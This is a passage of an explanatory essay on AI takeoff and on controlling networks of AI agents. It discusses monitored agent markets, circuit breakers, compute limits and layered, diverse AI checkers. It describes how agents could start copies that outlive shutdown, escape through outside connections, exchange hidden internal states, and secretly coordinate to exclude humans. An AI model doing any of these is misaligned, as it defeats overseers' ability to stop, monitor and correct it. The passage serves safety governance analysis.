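The strong version is weakened more, because it needs growth to continue through many rounds. A laboratory can rely on its existing chips and knowledge for a while, but later rounds would probably need more electricity, more factories and more experience of how AI works in use. If each round has to pass through the wider economy, the generation time can't be shorter than the time needed by the slowest necessary partner. The strong version then becomes a claim that a whole economy speeds up. Growth models with several linked sectors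 illustrate that this is possible, but it would be slower than a software loop and much easier to notice.

One project would also be less likely to gain control of the world before anyone could respond, which is the scenario Bostrom describes. A project that depends on thousands of suppliers and customers gives them ways to copy it, tax it or refuse to deal with it. This protection would weaken if one company came to own most of the AI workforce and the factories that serve it.

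### Controlling a network

Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a patchwork of agents has no release date and may have no owner. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring groups of agents as well as individual ones. Inspectors would track the hardest tasks that groups can solve and look for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. If ability grows gradually, there may be no obvious threshold, so inspectors would have to watch the trend.

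A network is also harder to switch off than a single agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warned that an agent might start copies or assistants on other machines, and that these could keep running after someone shut down the original. An off switch for one agent therefore isn't enough unless overseers also track all the work it has passed to others.

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents trade only inside a monitored market, with several layers of protection:

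- Every agent would have a verified human or corporate owner.
- An agent would deposit money before a high-risk task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.
- Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose abnormally fast.
- Agents that created new agents too quickly, or whose test scores suddenly jumped, would face limits on their computing power.
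- In an emergency, operators could disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the inside of one model. This advantage holds while agents exchange readable messages, but it would largely disappear if copies of a model exchanged their internal states or if agents did business outside the market. They accept that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every connection to that world gives agents a possible way out. People who must approve the agents' actions might not keep up with the volume, and careful agents might lose business to cheaper, careless ones.

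Layers of protection also work well only if they fail for different reasons. If ten per cent of harmful plans get past each of three independent checks, one in a thousand gets past all three. If the three checkers are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, as many as one in ten might. Evans and colleagues recommend AI systems with distinct values that check one another, as courts and separate branches of government do. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. But different stated values would not be enough if the same model made the same mistakes in every role.

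A society of AI systems could also be dangerous without any single one taking over. Hanson expects machines to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky fears that they could easily agree to exclude humans from those laws. Whether a network is safer than a single mind therefore depends largely on how easily machines can secretly coordinate. Copies of one model would probably coordinate most easily, and a company that wanted an efficient AI workforce would also choose copies.
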